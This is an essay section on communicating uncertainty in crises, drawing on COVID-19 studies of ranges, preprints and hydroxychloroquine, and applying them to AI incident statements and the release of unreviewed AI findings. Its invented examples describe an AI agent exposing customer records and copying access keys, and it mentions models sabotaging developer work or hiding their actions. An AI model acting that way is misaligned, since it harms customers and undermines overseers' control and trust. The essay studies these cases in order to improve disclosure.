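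In the same studies, adding "estimated" or "around" did no harm, but people didn't notice any uncertainty either, so these words don't work as a warning. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues wrote that unemployment had fallen by 116,000 "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)", and trust in the number held up. When they gave the same range without the central figure, or gave the central figure followed by ±99,000, trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Doubling or halving the width of a range did not change how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they didn't know what counts as a wide range for unemployment. A statement about an unfamiliar kind of incident should therefore say whether its range is wide and why.

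A range fits in the sentence that a reporter will copy, which partly addresses Sandman's complaint that doubts get lost before they reach the reader. The BBC test supports this, since readers noticed the range even in an ordinary news story.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier COVID-19 experiment in which people who saw forecast deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. Kerr's team never found that stating uncertainty raised trust. Researchers also disagree about whether people's existing opinions affect their reaction. When van der Bles's team presented migration statistics as a range, people for and against immigration reacted in the same way, though the subject divides Britons. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*,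 argue that the reaction depends on whether the evidence fits what the reader already believes. They expected stated uncertainty to reduce trust most when the evidence fit the reader's beliefs. If they are right, a developer that admits doubt about a reassuring finding would lose more trust among its admirers than among its critics.

Indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence, is more awkward to express than doubt about a number. In autumn 2020 Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic that put the chance of infection at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. The second of their two trials, with 1,191 people, compared labels describing the evidence as "low quality" or "high quality" with no label. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 4.07 with the low-quality label,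 4.48 with no label and 4.68 with the high-quality label. The difference between no label and the high-quality label was not statistically significant, so people who were told nothing about the evidence responded much as if they had been told it was good.

A writer who knows the evidence is weak but doesn't say so therefore gains unjustified trust, about a quarter of a standard deviation in this case. Labeling the evidence as low quality also made people think eye protection was less effective and, in the first trial but not the second, made them less inclined to wear it. Schneider and colleagues describe this as an ethical dilemma for health officials. An AI developer has less excuse for omitting the label, because it would profit from the added trust.

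### What candour costs now and saves later

Being open about uncertainty helps mostly after the facts change. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment run in November 2020, before the results of the vaccine trials were widely known. In it, 328 people in Britain were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, would significantly drive down infections and would allow restrictions to end. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow more precision, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then learned that, according to the most reliable research, the true figure was nearer to 40%.

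After the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. After the bad news, both measures fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap in trust of 0.34 standard deviations. The cautious speaker had also been wrong, though less emphatically, because the true figure lay outside the range they had given. The experiment can't show which part of the cautious announcement helped, because it differed from the confident one in its range, explanation and softer promises.

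Stedtnitz et al. found something similar in a December 2020 study of 2,165 people. Giving a range for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness didn't reduce people's belief in the figures or their willingness to take the vaccine. When the results were worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine.

In May and June 2020, Kreps and Kriner ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on the mathematical models that governments used to plan lockdowns (*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, 2020). Playing down uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but when projections later reversed, the gain shrank and trust in science could even fall. *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), Cornell University's account of the work, reports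 that alarming language about Georgia's early reopening raised support for using the models by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science.

The same experiments show that the effect of criticism depends on who makes it. When New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, disparaged the models, support for using them fell by 13%, while criticism from Republicans had no effect, apparently because people expected it. If the same pattern holds for AI, a developer's warning about its own model should carry more weight than one from a long-standing critic, and so should a developer's admission that it doesn't understand what its model did.

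Openness about drawbacks, as opposed to uncertainty, has an immediate downside. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages with specific ones, favourable or unfavourable, in preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Specific bad news made people less willing to accept a vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen, who led the study, argues that hesitancy caused by honest bad news is at least based on reasons, so the authorities can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having.

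Persuasive writing sometimes wins more support than balanced writing. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote promotional texts from official sources to include drawbacks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. In April 2021 they tested the vaccine version on 2,928 British adults who had not yet been vaccinated. Trust was 5.39 out of 7 for the balanced text and 5.28 for the promotional one, which is no real difference, and willingness to be vaccinated was the same. People with doubts about vaccines trusted the balanced text more. In a second study, on nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more, but the promotional one won more support for nuclear power. An AI developer that wants the public to support its technology is closer to the nuclear case than to the vaccine one, so honesty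 may not always serve its interests.

Surveys of what people want are also mixed. In *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* (Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), 2,011 Germans ranked four ways of reporting the course of the pandemic. The version with the most uncertainty came first (32.3%), but the one that explicitly denied any uncertainty came second (24.9%). People who thought the government's restrictions were exaggerated were somewhat more likely to favor the uncertain version as a reason to comply (39.4%) than people who thought them appropriate (33.6%).

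*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 763 Germans who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Just over a third (34.7%) said that what politicians and scientists told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, while 11.8% had become more open-minded. The sceptical group's most common complaints were that official claims hadn't matched events, and that a vaccine described as 90% effective hadn't stopped people they knew from catching the virus. Despite these complaints, when respondents chose the most trustworthy of four messages, the fully transparent one did no better (28.3%) than one that gave only the flattering 90% figure (29.0%).

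Wegwarth and colleagues also describe how Anthony Fauci, the US president's chief medical adviser, raised his public estimate of how many people needed vaccinating for herd immunity in steps, from 60–70% to 85%. He explained that his earlier figures had partly reflected what he thought the public would accept. Scientists normally revise estimates when they get new evidence, but after that explanation the public could not tell which of his revisions had been made for that reason.

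The experiments support stating uncertainty, but the evidence is limited. Most recorded what people said minutes after reading about an imagined or distant event, and participants in Batteux's study only read that a week had passed between the announcement and the bad news. No participants had to act on what they read, for example by getting an injection or changing a password. In Kerr's vaccine experiment, people's existing opinion of the vaccines predicted their trust far better than the message they had read. Real officials also issue dozens of statements over months, and no one has measured whether the small effects add up or fade.

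### Telling people what to do and when they will hear more

The CDC's principles include promoting action, because frightened people cope better when they have something useful to do. A first statement should say who needs to act, what they should do and by when, and tell everyone else that they don't need to do anything. That last message is easy to forget, and without it a problem that affects a few hundred people can worry millions.

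The writer has to give advice before the facts are certain, and so must choose whether to base it on the milder or the more severe end of the plausible range. If the action is easy, such as replacing a password, it makes sense to recommend it to everyone who might be affected. If the action is disruptive, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, the writer needs stronger evidence first and should say what finding would lead to that recommendation.

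CDC also recommends anticipatory guidance, which means telling people what is likely to happen next. For an uncertain number, that means saying which way it will probably move. The next update should come at a fixed time, even if there is nothing new. The British government held a televised briefing every day from mid-March until late June 2020, so people at least knew when they would hear more. The experiments provide almost no evidence about this part. Albarracin, Schwarz and Oyserman (2024), in *Health Communication and Behavioral Change*, list as an open research question how officials can present changes in advice so that the public concludes that "science works as intended" rather than "the experts are clueless".

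### An invented example

Suppose that a developer discovers one morning that its AI agent, which manages customers' accounts, has put some of their records on a public web page. The company, the incident and all the figures here are invented. Engineers have confirmed that the page contained 40 accounts. The agent had access to 900, so the true number lies between 40 and 900. A hurried press office might publish this:

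> We recently found and fixed an issue that affected a small number of customers. We want to reassure you that there is no evidence of misuse. We believe about 40 accounts were involved, but we are not certain of that number. The security of your data is our highest priority, and we will share more information in due course.

A better statement might run as follows:

> At 9 o'clock this morning we found that one of our AI agents had put customers' account records on a web page that anyone could open. We took the page down at 9.40 and switched the agent off. We are sorry, and we know this is worrying. The agent exposed between 40 and 900 accounts. We have confirmed 40 and are still checking the other 860 it could reach, so the confirmed number will probably rise. The records include names, email addresses and access keys. We do not yet know whether anyone copied them, or why the agent published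 them. All of this comes from our own logs, which nobody outside the company has checked. If you have used the agent since 1 December, please replace your access key in your account settings today, without waiting to hear from us. If you have not used it since then, you do not need to do anything. We will never contact you to ask for your password. We will post an update here at 6 o'clock this evening, even if we have learned nothing new. If any of this turns out to be wrong, we will say so on this page.

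The figure matters most. "About 40" is the smallest number that could be true, and the real one may be more than 20 times larger. If the company later has to announce 300, customers who read the first version will learn that things are worse than they were told. The confident speaker in Batteux's experiment lost the most trust in that situation. Customers who read the second version will have seen a range that includes 300. The first version also adds the kind of vague admission that did worst in the experiments. The doubt it expresses is misleading too, because the number can go up but not down.

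Van der Bles's team found that a range without a central figure reduced trust in the number. That is a drawback here because the company has no honest central figure to give. Nothing in the logs makes the midpoint of 470 likelier than 60 or 850. Stating that 40 accounts are confirmed and explaining where the 900 comes from gives readers some solid information, although nobody has tested whether this restores the lost trust. Journalists will probably write "up to 900 accounts", and the company should accept that.

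The better version replaces "no evidence of any misuse" with a plain statement that the company doesn't know whether anyone copied the records. It also replaces "we have fixed it," which nobody can know while the cause is unknown, with only the two things the engineers have done. Finally, it describes what happened instead of calling it "an issue." Customers can't use a description that vague, and when they learn from a newspaper that an AI agent was responsible, they will reasonably suspect that the company chose the word to hide it.

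The first version gives customers nothing to do, although a stranger could be using their access keys that afternoon. The second addresses all 900 customers. If replacing a key takes five minutes and only the 40 confirmed accounts were on the page, the other 860 customers will have wasted about 72 hours in total. That is a small loss compared with leaving hundreds of keys exposed while the engineers finish counting. The line about passwords is there because fraudsters often send fake warnings after a public breach.

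The statement replaces "highest priority" with an apology and "in due course" with a specific time. Both changes are based on the practical guidance, since none of the experiments tested them. Naming six o'clock also helps the company, because it gives the engineers a deadline and the press office something to tell anyone who calls before then.

A press office would most like to delete the sentence about the logs. Without it, readers will tend to assume that the evidence is good, as Schneider's participants did when the graphic had no label. Including the sentence will probably reduce trust in the company somewhat that day, but customers are right to withhold that trust until an outsider has looked at the logs.

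## Deciding whether and how to release unreviewed findings

Soon after the first statement, engineers may work out why the agent published the records, or a university team may show that other companies' agents do the same. Nobody independent has checked these findings, so whoever holds them must choose between publishing now and waiting. Medical researchers made that choice tens of thousands of times in 2020, usually by posting a preprint, and other researchers later checked how well the preprints had held up.

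### A quarter of the literature

Within ten months of the first confirmed case, scientists had released over 125,000 papers on COVID-19. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, counted 30,260 preprints among them, about a quarter of the total. By the end of April 2020, when officials had the least evidence, the share was about 35%. Throughout the Zika and West African Ebola epidemics, researchers posted 78 preprints on Zika and 10 on Ebola to bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. In the first ten months of COVID-19, they posted 10,232 preprints on the disease to bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv. Of the scientists responsible for these, 85% had never posted to either server before.

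Staff at the two servers screen papers for problems such as plagiarism and unfounded medical claims, but they don't review the science. medRxiv tells readers that preprints should not guide medical practice and that the news media should not report them as established. But preprints were often the only source available. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) followed trials that first appeared as preprints in 2021 and found a median of 186 days between preprint and journal publication.

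### How often the conclusions changed

Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared the abstracts of 184 preprints, 87 about COVID-19 and 97 about other subjects, with those of the journal articles they became. Four readers marked and graded every change in meaning, and counted a discrete change in a main conclusion as "major". They found major changes in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others. More than half of all the abstracts had smaller changes that strengthened, softened or slightly altered a conclusion. Only one of the 184 articles contradicted its preprint.

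Preprints of randomised trials were more reliable. Journals had published 119 of the 152 trials in Bai's sample by October 2022, and 65 of those 119 differed from the preprint in their outcomes, analyses, sample size or results. Only two changed their main conclusion. In one, a new statistical method changed the finding from treatment failure to success. In the other, a favourable preprint was withdrawn because of errors in the analysis, and the published paper reported an unfavourable result.

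*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest figure. It examined 139 studies of treatments, lockdowns and other measures that had appeared as both a preprint and an article or as successive preprints. The results or the conclusion changed in 63 (45%), and the conclusion changed in 33 (24%). One trial of an HIV drug combination first reported side effects in 24% of the patients who took it. Three weeks later, after the trial had grown from 44 patients to 86, the figure was 35%. The first version did not describe the results as preliminary.

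*Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) examined the clinical studies that appeared on medRxiv in September 2020 and later in a journal. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* (Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues, 2022) examined the preprints that four leading medical journals had cited.

| Study | Preprints compared | What counted as a changed conclusion | Share changed |
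|---|---|---|---|
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 studies of interventions, to August 2020 | A shift between positive, neutral and negative, or in whether the authors admitted uncertainty | 24% |
| Brierley and colleagues | 87 on COVID-19 that journals had published by April 2020 | A discrete change in a main conclusion | 17% |
| Gehanno and colleagues | 124 that leading journals cited in 2020 | Much the same as for Oikonomidi | 15% |
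| Janda and colleagues | 547 clinical studies, about half on COVID-19 | The authors no longer drew the same or a similar conclusion | 4% |
| Bai and colleagues | 119 randomised trials from 2021 | A claim of benefit appeared or disappeared | 2% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definitions. The most common change that Oikonomidi's team recorded was added uncertainty about a favourable claim, which Bai's team would not have counted. The type of study matters too, because researchers running a trial usually settle their main question and method before they see any results. Janda's team also compared the journal article with the latest version of the preprint, so they did not count errors that researchers had already fixed after online criticism. The team disclosed in its paper that one member had co-founded medRxiv.

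All these figures probably make preprints look better than they are, because they mostly leave out preprints that no journal published. By the end of April 2020 journals had published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints on the two servers, so Brierley and colleagues were studying the few that were published fastest. Of the 182 preprints in Gehanno's sample, 58 had still not appeared in a journal by September 2021. The missing preprints also differ from the published ones. In Bai's sample, trials with a low risk of bias reached a journal at about three times the rate of those with a high risk.

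The share of trials with a wrong conclusion would be 2 in 152, or about 1%, if all 33 of Bai's unpublished trials were sound, and 35 in 152, or 23%, if all 33 were wrong. The second assumption is far too harsh, since researchers abandon papers for many reasons, but we can't tell from the published pairs alone where in that range the true share lies.

A finding can also match its journal version and still be wrong. *The Lancet*'s hydroxychloroquine paper passed peer review and was later retracted. *Open science saves lives* (Besançon, Peiffer-Smadja and colleagues, 2021) examined 8,455 COVID-19 articles with known submission and acceptance dates, and found that journals had accepted 699 of them on the day of submission or the day after. Of the research articles accepted that quickly, 31.7% had an author on the journal's editorial board. It is hard to believe that all 699 were reviewed carefully.

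### What happens with ten preprints

Official advice seldom depends on a single paper. Suppose a briefing draws on ten COVID-19 preprints, each with a 17.2% chance of a major change to its conclusions. The chance that none changes is 0.828^10, or about 15%, so the chance that at least one changes is about 85%. On average, between one and two will change.

That figure is uncertain because Brierley's rate comes from only 87 papers. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 27%, which would put the figure between 68% and 95%. Brierley's rate also describes material changes, most of which are not reversals. Only 1 in 184 of Brierley's articles contradicted its preprint, and at that rate the chance of at least one contradiction among ten is only about 5%. At Bai's rate for trials, it is 16%.

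The calculation also assumes that the ten papers succeed or fail independently, which they often don't. Surgisphere's data went into several papers, and many early studies of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin shared the same weaknesses. If ten preprints all used one dataset, the chance that any of them changes would fall to 17%, but all ten would change together. Someone preparing a briefing should therefore count the separate datasets behind it as well as the papers, and check whether the advice would still hold if any one dataset were withdrawn.

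### An early release that helped and one that misled

In mid-March 2020 a team in Guangzhou and Hong Kong posted a preprint about how infectious people are before they feel ill. The team used throat swabs from 94 patients and data on 77 pairs of people in which one had infected the other to estimate that 44% of transmission could happen before the first symptoms. If that was right, isolating people with symptoms could not stop the epidemic on its own. *Nature Medicine* published the paper on 15 April. By then the US government had recommended cloth face coverings, citing the risk of spread by people without symptoms. Other groups had reported similar evidence, so the recommendation can't be credited to this preprint alone, but officials who had waited for journal publication would have lost weeks.

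In August the journal corrected the paper because other scientists had found a mistake in the computer code that the reviewers had missed. People became infectious earlier than the team had thought, but the estimate of 44% stood. These scientists could find the mistake because the team had shared its code.

On 31 January 2020, researchers in Delhi posted a misleading preprint on bioRxiv about four short insertions in the virus's spike protein, which they said bore an "uncanny similarity" to parts of HIV. Other scientists soon replied that sequences so short match those of many organisms, and that related bat viruses carry some of the same ones. The Delhi researchers withdrew the paper on 2 February. By then, according to *Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022), it had set off a discussion on social media about whether the virus was an engineered weapon, an idea that grew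 into one of the leading conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Probably in response, bioRxiv put a warning on its website that preprints are preliminary reports.

Neither team waited for peer review, so speed can't explain why one release did good and the other did harm. The Guangzhou estimate agreed with what other groups were finding, and the precautions it supported, such as covering one's face, were easy to take. The HIV claim would have been astonishing if true, and it encouraged people to blame somebody. Anyone could also have tested it easily by comparing the sequences with those in a public database. A virologist who read the draft the day before its release would probably have stopped it. Releasing the paper openly did bring criticism quickly, but the idea persisted after the paper was withdrawn.

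Publicity can also damage a preprint unfairly. Germany's largest newspaper ran a front-page attack on a draft paper about the amount of virus in infected children, heavily criticising some preliminary analyses and ignoring that the paper was a preprint. Scientists who post a draft for colleagues to improve can't assume that everyone else will read it as a draft.

### Whether a warning label helps

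Early release would be safer if readers discounted unreviewed findings. Wingen and colleagues tested whether they do in five experiments. In four of them, people read short descriptions of five findings in psychology and economics and rated their credibility on a seven-point scale. Some read that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles, others that they came from preprints. In the other experiment, people rated the two kinds of publication side by side.

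| Experiment | Participants | What they learned about preprints | Peer-reviewed | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 in Germany | Only the word "preprint" | 4.24 | 4.09 |
| 2 | 466 in the US | Only the word "preprint" | 4.73 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 52 in Germany | A paragraph explaining peer review | 5.63 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 113 students in Germany | The same paragraph | 4.15 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 727 in the US | That preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.65 | 4.42 |
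| 5 | The same | A short explanation of peer review | 4.65 | 4.39 or 4.31 |

The last row gives two figures, one for an explanation that seemed to come from the preprint's authors and one for an explanation with no stated source. The differences in the first two experiments were not statistically significant, so the word "preprint" meant little to people. An explanation made them more cautious. In the fifth experiment, a bare statement that preprints are not peer reviewed worked about as well as the explanation. Only 15.5% of the 200 recent preprints the team read from two social science servers told readers that the work had not been peer reviewed.

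All five findings had been published in *Nature* or *Science*, so the "preprint" label lowered people's confidence in work that had passed peer review. A later project that repeated social science experiments from those two journals failed to reproduce two of the five. Participants could not have identified those two from the "preprint" and "peer-reviewed" labels.

Experiments with news articles gave more discouraging results. *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2023) reports an April 2021 experiment in which 415 American adults were given an article about whether side effects show that a vaccine is working. Some versions called the research a preprint and briefly explained the term, and others called it "a study". The label did not affect how uncertain people thought the science was, their trust in the scientists or the article, or their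 attitude to the vaccine. Cautious wording of the claims themselves ("may", "could", "we do not know") made people see more uncertainty, but it also made them trust the scientists and the article slightly less and feel slightly less inclined to be vaccinated. About a quarter gave an accepted meaning when asked what "preprint" meant. Some thought it was a news story that had not yet gone to press.

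Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, tested a fuller label, which added that outside experts had not evaluated the study and no journal had published it. Both the 431 adults and the 837 students in their experiments noticed it, but only the students concluded that the science was less certain. Adults who noticed the label more tended to think the science was more certain. One possible reason is that some people think a preprint is a finished article about to appear on paper. *Public Understanding of Preprints* found this misreading among 1,702 definitions that participants in the same research programme wrote. Reading a definition in the news article helped students, but not the general public, explain the term.

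Differences between the experiments could explain why their results seem to conflict. Wingen's team excluded people who twice failed questions about what they had read, roughly three in ten of those recruited for the fifth experiment. Everyone left therefore knew that the findings were unreviewed, whereas newspaper readers may miss this. Wingen's participants also had almost nothing except the label to go on, while Ratcliff's read a whole article in which a scientist sounded confident about the vaccine. The comparison groups differed too, because Ratcliff's control group read about "a study" and never learned that anyone had reviewed it. The effects in Wingen's fifth experiment were also only 0.21 to 0.33 standard deviations, and an experiment of Ratcliff's size can easily miss an effect that small.

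Labeling findings as unreviewed seems to do little harm, and it seems to help people who notice the label and already have some idea of what peer review is for. In Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues' *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (2025), disclosing that the research was a preprint made no difference overall. But people who noticed the disclosure found the reporting and the scientists more credible, except for Republicans who took it to mean that the science was uncertain.

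In the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint*, researchers advise journalists to explain peer review briefly and warn that the findings may change. Hilda Bastian, a scientist who writes for PLOS Blogs, is stricter in *What's Wrong With How We Talk About Preprints?* She notes that only 10% of the general public in the study of definitions defined "preprint" in a technically correct way, and argues that journalists must vet a preprint before reporting it because a caveat "doesn't really get anyone off the hook". Her argument applies even more strongly to those who release a finding, since only they can have it checked before anyone else sees it.

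### A release procedure for AI findings

Of the 1,399 COVID-19 preprints that Janda's team identified from September 2020, 77% had passed peer review and appeared in a journal within two years. Many findings about an AI incident will appear only as posts on a company's website, which no journal will review, so the company or laboratory has to arrange a review itself. The procedure below is an inference from the pandemic record, and nobody has tested it in an AI crisis.

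The first step is to decide which findings can wait for an outside check. Suppose that a check takes two days and catches half of all material errors, and that 17% of findings contain one. The check then prevents a bad release about once in every twelve findings, so it is worth the delay if a false release would do more than twelve times as much harm as two days' silence. These numbers are rough, but they are good enough to help distinguish findings that can wait from those that can't. "The model deliberately hid what it was doing" can wait. Like the HIV claim, it would spread worldwide within hours, and hardly anyone's safety depends on hearing it tonight. "Agents with this setting can expose customers' keys" is more urgent because customers can change the setting at once. A developer can publish that advice immediately and hold back the explanation of why the agents do it until somebody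 has checked it.

Before release, two or three reviewers with no stake in the result should read the draft, and at least one should try to repeat the main test. Journals showed in 2020 that review can be quick. The median COVID-19 paper spent six days in review in the first months of the pandemic, and *Royal Society Open Science* promised to review plans for COVID-19 studies within seven days. Volunteer comments after release are not a substitute. In Oikonomidi's sample, 92% of the preprints that later became articles had received no comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists criticise papers.

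Public reviews of preprints are useful when people write them. Volunteers from ASAPbio, a group that promotes preprints, publicly reviewed *Public Understanding of Preprints*. They asked whether its standard for an accurate definition was too lenient, questioned one of its statistical tests and requested the underlying answers. Besançon and colleagues want journals to publish review reports and state how many reviewers took part and how long each had. A developer could publish the same information on its own website, including any objections it did not accept.

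There is some precedent in AI for outside review. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR published a review of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument, which was more informative than an endorsement would have been. But Anthropic invited the review, and a developer under pressure could choose not to invite one. It would be better to agree on the reviewers, their access and their right to publish before anything goes wrong.

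Stated confidence levels would be more useful if each were tied to something outsiders can verify. The label "preliminary" gives readers very little information, and a company could call its finding "high confidence" just because its staff feel sure. In an invented example, a developer reports that its agent copies access keys when it can't finish a task.

| Confidence | Condition | How the release might put it |
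|---|---|---|
| Low | Only the developer has seen the data | "This happened in 6 of 200 test runs. Nobody outside the company has checked the result." |
| Moderate | Outside reviewers have examined the data and found no serious error | "Two outside reviewers read the records of all 200 runs and agreed with our count." |
| High | Outsiders have repeated the test and got a similar result | "A university team ran the test 200 times on its own computers and saw this 9 times." |

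Each claim needs its own confidence level, because a developer may have good evidence of what an agent did and almost none of why. The number also needs a range, since six cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%, provided the test runs resemble real use. This wording will probably reduce trust somewhat, as cautious language did in Ratcliff's 2023 experiment. Wicke and colleagues found no such loss with milder hedges, but their study came later and concerned booster shots, when people may have grown used to uncertainty.

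Besançon's team recommend that authors share their raw data and analysis code by default, or give a valid reason for withholding them. An author who can't share should let a trusted third party with no conflict of interest confirm, in a signed public report, that the data exist and support the results. Surgisphere refused to allow even this check. For an AI finding, the data would include the agent's instructions, the full record of each run, the exact version of the model and the number of runs the developer left out. The developer also has to keep that version available so that reviewers can repeat the tests.

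Privacy and security can be good reasons not to publish records, but neither prevents a reviewer from reading them confidentially. If a company refuses private inspection as well, readers should treat the finding as low confidence, however careful the write-up is.

A developer can also write down in advance which tests it will run and what would count as a failure, so that people are less likely to suspect it of publishing only its best results. Medical researchers call this preregistration. Besançon's team caution that nobody reviews the plan at that stage and that some researchers departed from theirs without saying why. In a crisis, the developer could send the outside reviewers a dated page before the first test, which would take perhaps an hour to write.

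Finally, the release needs a version number, a date and one permanent address, because old versions stay in circulation. Gehanno's team found that 51 of the 182 preprints cited in the leading journals had already appeared as journal articles when the citing paper came out, and the data or conclusions had changed in 21 of those. medRxiv was supposed to link each preprint to its published article, but the link was missing for 53 of the 124 that journals had published. An engineer who finds a developer's post three weeks after an incident should be able to tell from the top of the page whether anything in it has changed.

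## Using early evidence in policy without acting too soon or too late

Even when a laboratory clearly labels a finding as preliminary, officials still have to decide whether to act on it. During the pandemic, governments acted too soon on some findings and too late on others. The United States shipped millions of courses of a malaria drug based on evidence that was discredited within weeks, while many health agencies were slow to tell people to cover their faces or open windows.

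### Acting on weak evidence

On 20 March 2020 a team in Marseille published a small study of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug also used to treat lupus. After six days, 14 of the 20 patients who took it no longer had detectable virus in the nose, compared with 2 of the 16 who didn't. The comparison was poor, partly because the untreated patients came from other hospitals or had refused the protocol, according to Health Policy Watch's *Publisher Retracts Controversial COVID-19 Treatment Study*. The team had also dropped six of its original 26 treated patients from the analysis, including three who went into intensive care and one who died.

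Eight days later, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of the drug. In a memo looking back on the decision, the agency said it had relied on laboratory tests, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, the French study, and existing recommendations for the drug in several countries (FDA, 2020). The law required only that it be "reasonable to believe" that the drug might work and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency limited the authorisation to hospital patients who could not join a trial. Doctors were already prescribing the drug widely, and people who took it for other illnesses were struggling to get it.

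That is a fair defence of a decision made in a week, but politics was also involved. President Trump had promoted the drug repeatedly, and The Nation's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) describes harsh criticism of the FDA for putting politics ahead of science. BARDA, a federal agency that develops emergency medicines, had formally requested the authorisation. Its director, Rick Bright, lost the post in April and later filed a whistleblower complaint. One of Bright's objections was that some imported doses came from factories the FDA had not inspected, according to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020). The FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the drugs.

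On 5 June 2020 the RECOVERY trial in British hospitals stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine. Of the 1,542 patients randomly assigned to the drug, 25.7% had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results ruled out any meaningful benefit. The FDA revoked the drug's emergency authorisation ten days later.

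The revocation memo also shows that the FDA could have avoided part of the mistake in March. The original decision relied on papers that compared the concentration of the drug in lung tissue with the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish. When the FDA's pharmacologists reviewed those papers again, they concluded that only the drug circulating freely outside cells counts, and that the authorised doses would leave far too little of it to stop the virus. A dose high enough to work would have been toxic. Almost everything needed for this calculation was already available in March.

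Doctors also learned almost nothing from the authorisation. By 22 May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million seven-day courses. Hospitals were supposed to report how each patient fared, but by 26 May the government had results for only 1,763 people, with no comparison group. FDA staff also reviewed eleven non-randomised studies comparing treated and untreated patients, and judged them too weak to settle whether the drug worked or was safe. At the start of April, Britain's chief medical officers had written to hospitals asking doctors to enrol patients in trials and not to give unproven drugs outside them. The RECOVERY trial had its answer in eleven weeks, largely because doctors followed this advice.

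An alarm about hydroxychloroquine turned out to be as badly founded as the hope. It came from the Surgisphere paper, which *The Lancet* published on 22 May and later retracted. The paper claimed to cover 96,032 hospital patients on six continents and reported 1.3 times as many deaths among those who took the drug, according to the University of Melbourne's *COVID-19 Retraction of articles from The Lancet*. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial* reports that the day after the paper came out, the WHO decided to stop enrolling patients for the drug in Solidarity, its own multinational trial.

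Other authorities followed. The British regulator halted enrolment in COPCOV, a trial of whether the drug could prevent infection, and France and other countries asked researchers to pause similar trials, according to MORU, the Bangkok research unit that ran COPCOV. Health Policy Watch's *The Lancet Retracts Hydroxychloroquine Paper* reports that France also withdrew its advice allowing wider use of the drug. The WHO resumed its trial on 3 June, the day before the retraction, and dropped the drug for good two weeks later, after better trials had shown it was ineffective.

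The WHO's decision is easier to defend than the FDA's. If the paper had been right, the organisation would have been recruiting volunteers for a treatment that was killing them. It called the step a "temporary pause", according to Lab Online's *Controversial hydroxychloroquine study retracted*, and the pause lasted eleven days. But RECOVERY handled the paper better. Its monitoring board looked at the trial's own randomised patients, saw no reason to stop, and let recruitment continue. The paper also contained warning signs that anyone could check, such as reporting more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded at that point. COPCOV was probably the trial harmed most. It had planned to recruit 40,000 people and ended with fewer than 5,000, and the pause was one of several reasons.

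With ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, the problem arose when researchers combined studies. In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt posted a preprint of a trial in which 2 of 200 patients on ivermectin had died, compared with 24 of 200 in the comparison group. Pooled analyses give more weight to trials that contain more information, and few other ivermectin trials had recorded many deaths, so this one strongly influenced the combined results. In mid-2021 Andrew Bryant and colleagues estimated from the pooled trials that ivermectin reduced deaths by 62%, and Andrew Hill's group at the University of Liverpool estimated 56%.

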